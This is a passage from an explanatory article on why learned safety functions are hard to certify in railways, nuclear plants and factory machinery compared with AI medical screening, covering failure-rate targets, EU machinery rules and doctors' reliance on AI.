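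Replacing that driver is hard. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall would be about 10 pixels high in the image from a camera with 100 pixels per degree. The EU-funded project SMART tested obstacle detection on a freight train in Serbia, using several kinds of camera and a neural network that estimated distance from an object's apparent size. In Germany, the Siemens-led project safe.trAIn began work in 2022 on how to argue that learned perception is safe enough for driverless regional trains.

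Such trials can measure how often a system misses a test dummy on the track. They can't show that it meets a SIL 4 failure rate, which would take 1,000 trains running day and night for 34 years without a failure. Trains also can't steer around an obstacle, so detecting it late is often no better than missing it.

### Reactors and factory machines

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI. The regulators advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person. They also advise developers to build on established nuclear engineering, keep people's roles clear, and make sure the plant remains safe if the AI fails. The principles are not binding and include no method for calculating a neural network's failure rate.

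Nuclear plants also produce little data about the events that matter most. The world's roughly 440 power reactors together run for fewer than 4 million hours a year, and serious accidents are extremely rare, so a learned shutdown system would have almost no real examples to train on. Plants can more easily use AI for work that people check. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, has introduced a generative AI tool that helps staff search technical documents.

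The European Union's new rules for factory machines are less restrictive about learned safety functions. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes too close. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must also set limits that the system cannot exceed as it evolves.

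The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which leaves its scope uncertain. It clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover one that the manufacturer trained and then froze, because that network no longer evolves, although its behaviour came from machine learning. If the rule excludes frozen networks, it misses most of the learned models that manufacturers would realistically sell, even though these share the problems of unexplained behaviour with networks that keep learning.

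### Why the answers differ

The table compares a medical device with three industrial safety functions. The industrial figures are typical targets.

| System | Failures people accept | People harmed by one failure | Chance for someone to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in breast screening | About one cancer in five missed | One | A radiologist reads every image |
| Railway signalling | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | Up to hundreds | Usually too late |
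| Reactor shutdown software | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | Potentially thousands | Sometimes |
| Guard on a factory machine | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | Usually one | Almost none |

The acceptable failure rate matters most, because it determines whether a trial is possible. Screening was useful even when two radiologists missed a quarter of cancers, so researchers could measure an improvement within a few years. The limits for railways and reactors are so strict partly because one failure can harm many people at once. A factory guard needs to be so reliable more because workers are exposed to the danger so often. A worker might reach into a machine 1,000 times in a shift, so a guard that failed once in 1,000 times would cause about one injury a day. A missed cancer, by contrast, usually leaves a woman no worse off than if she had not gone for screening.

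Factories also have good alternatives to learned devices. A light curtain stops a machine when a hand breaks a beam, and engineers can analyse every way the curtain might fail. Radiologists had no such reason to keep using the older, engineered mammography software.

Having a human make the decision matters less than it appears from the table. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking the result. In 900 patients, the software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which met the targets set for FDA authorisation. The FDA could accept it without a human check because the trial had measured its errors and the disease usually develops slowly enough for a later examination to find cases the software missed.

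Doctors are also an unreliable check on AI. Sánchez cites experiments in which their accuracy fell sharply when the software's suggestion was wrong. In another study, doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. They may have lost practice, which would make them a weaker safeguard, but the study compared two periods, so something else may have changed.

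A medical error can also affect many patients at once, because hundreds of clinics may run the same network and a bad update would reach all of them. In MASAI, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or doctors diagnosed soon afterwards. At that rate, an update that lowered sensitivity by 10 percentage points would cause a programme screening a million women to miss about 800 more cancers. A railway accident with that many victims would stop the trains the same day, but these victims would be scattered across many clinics, and some of their cancers would take two years to appear.
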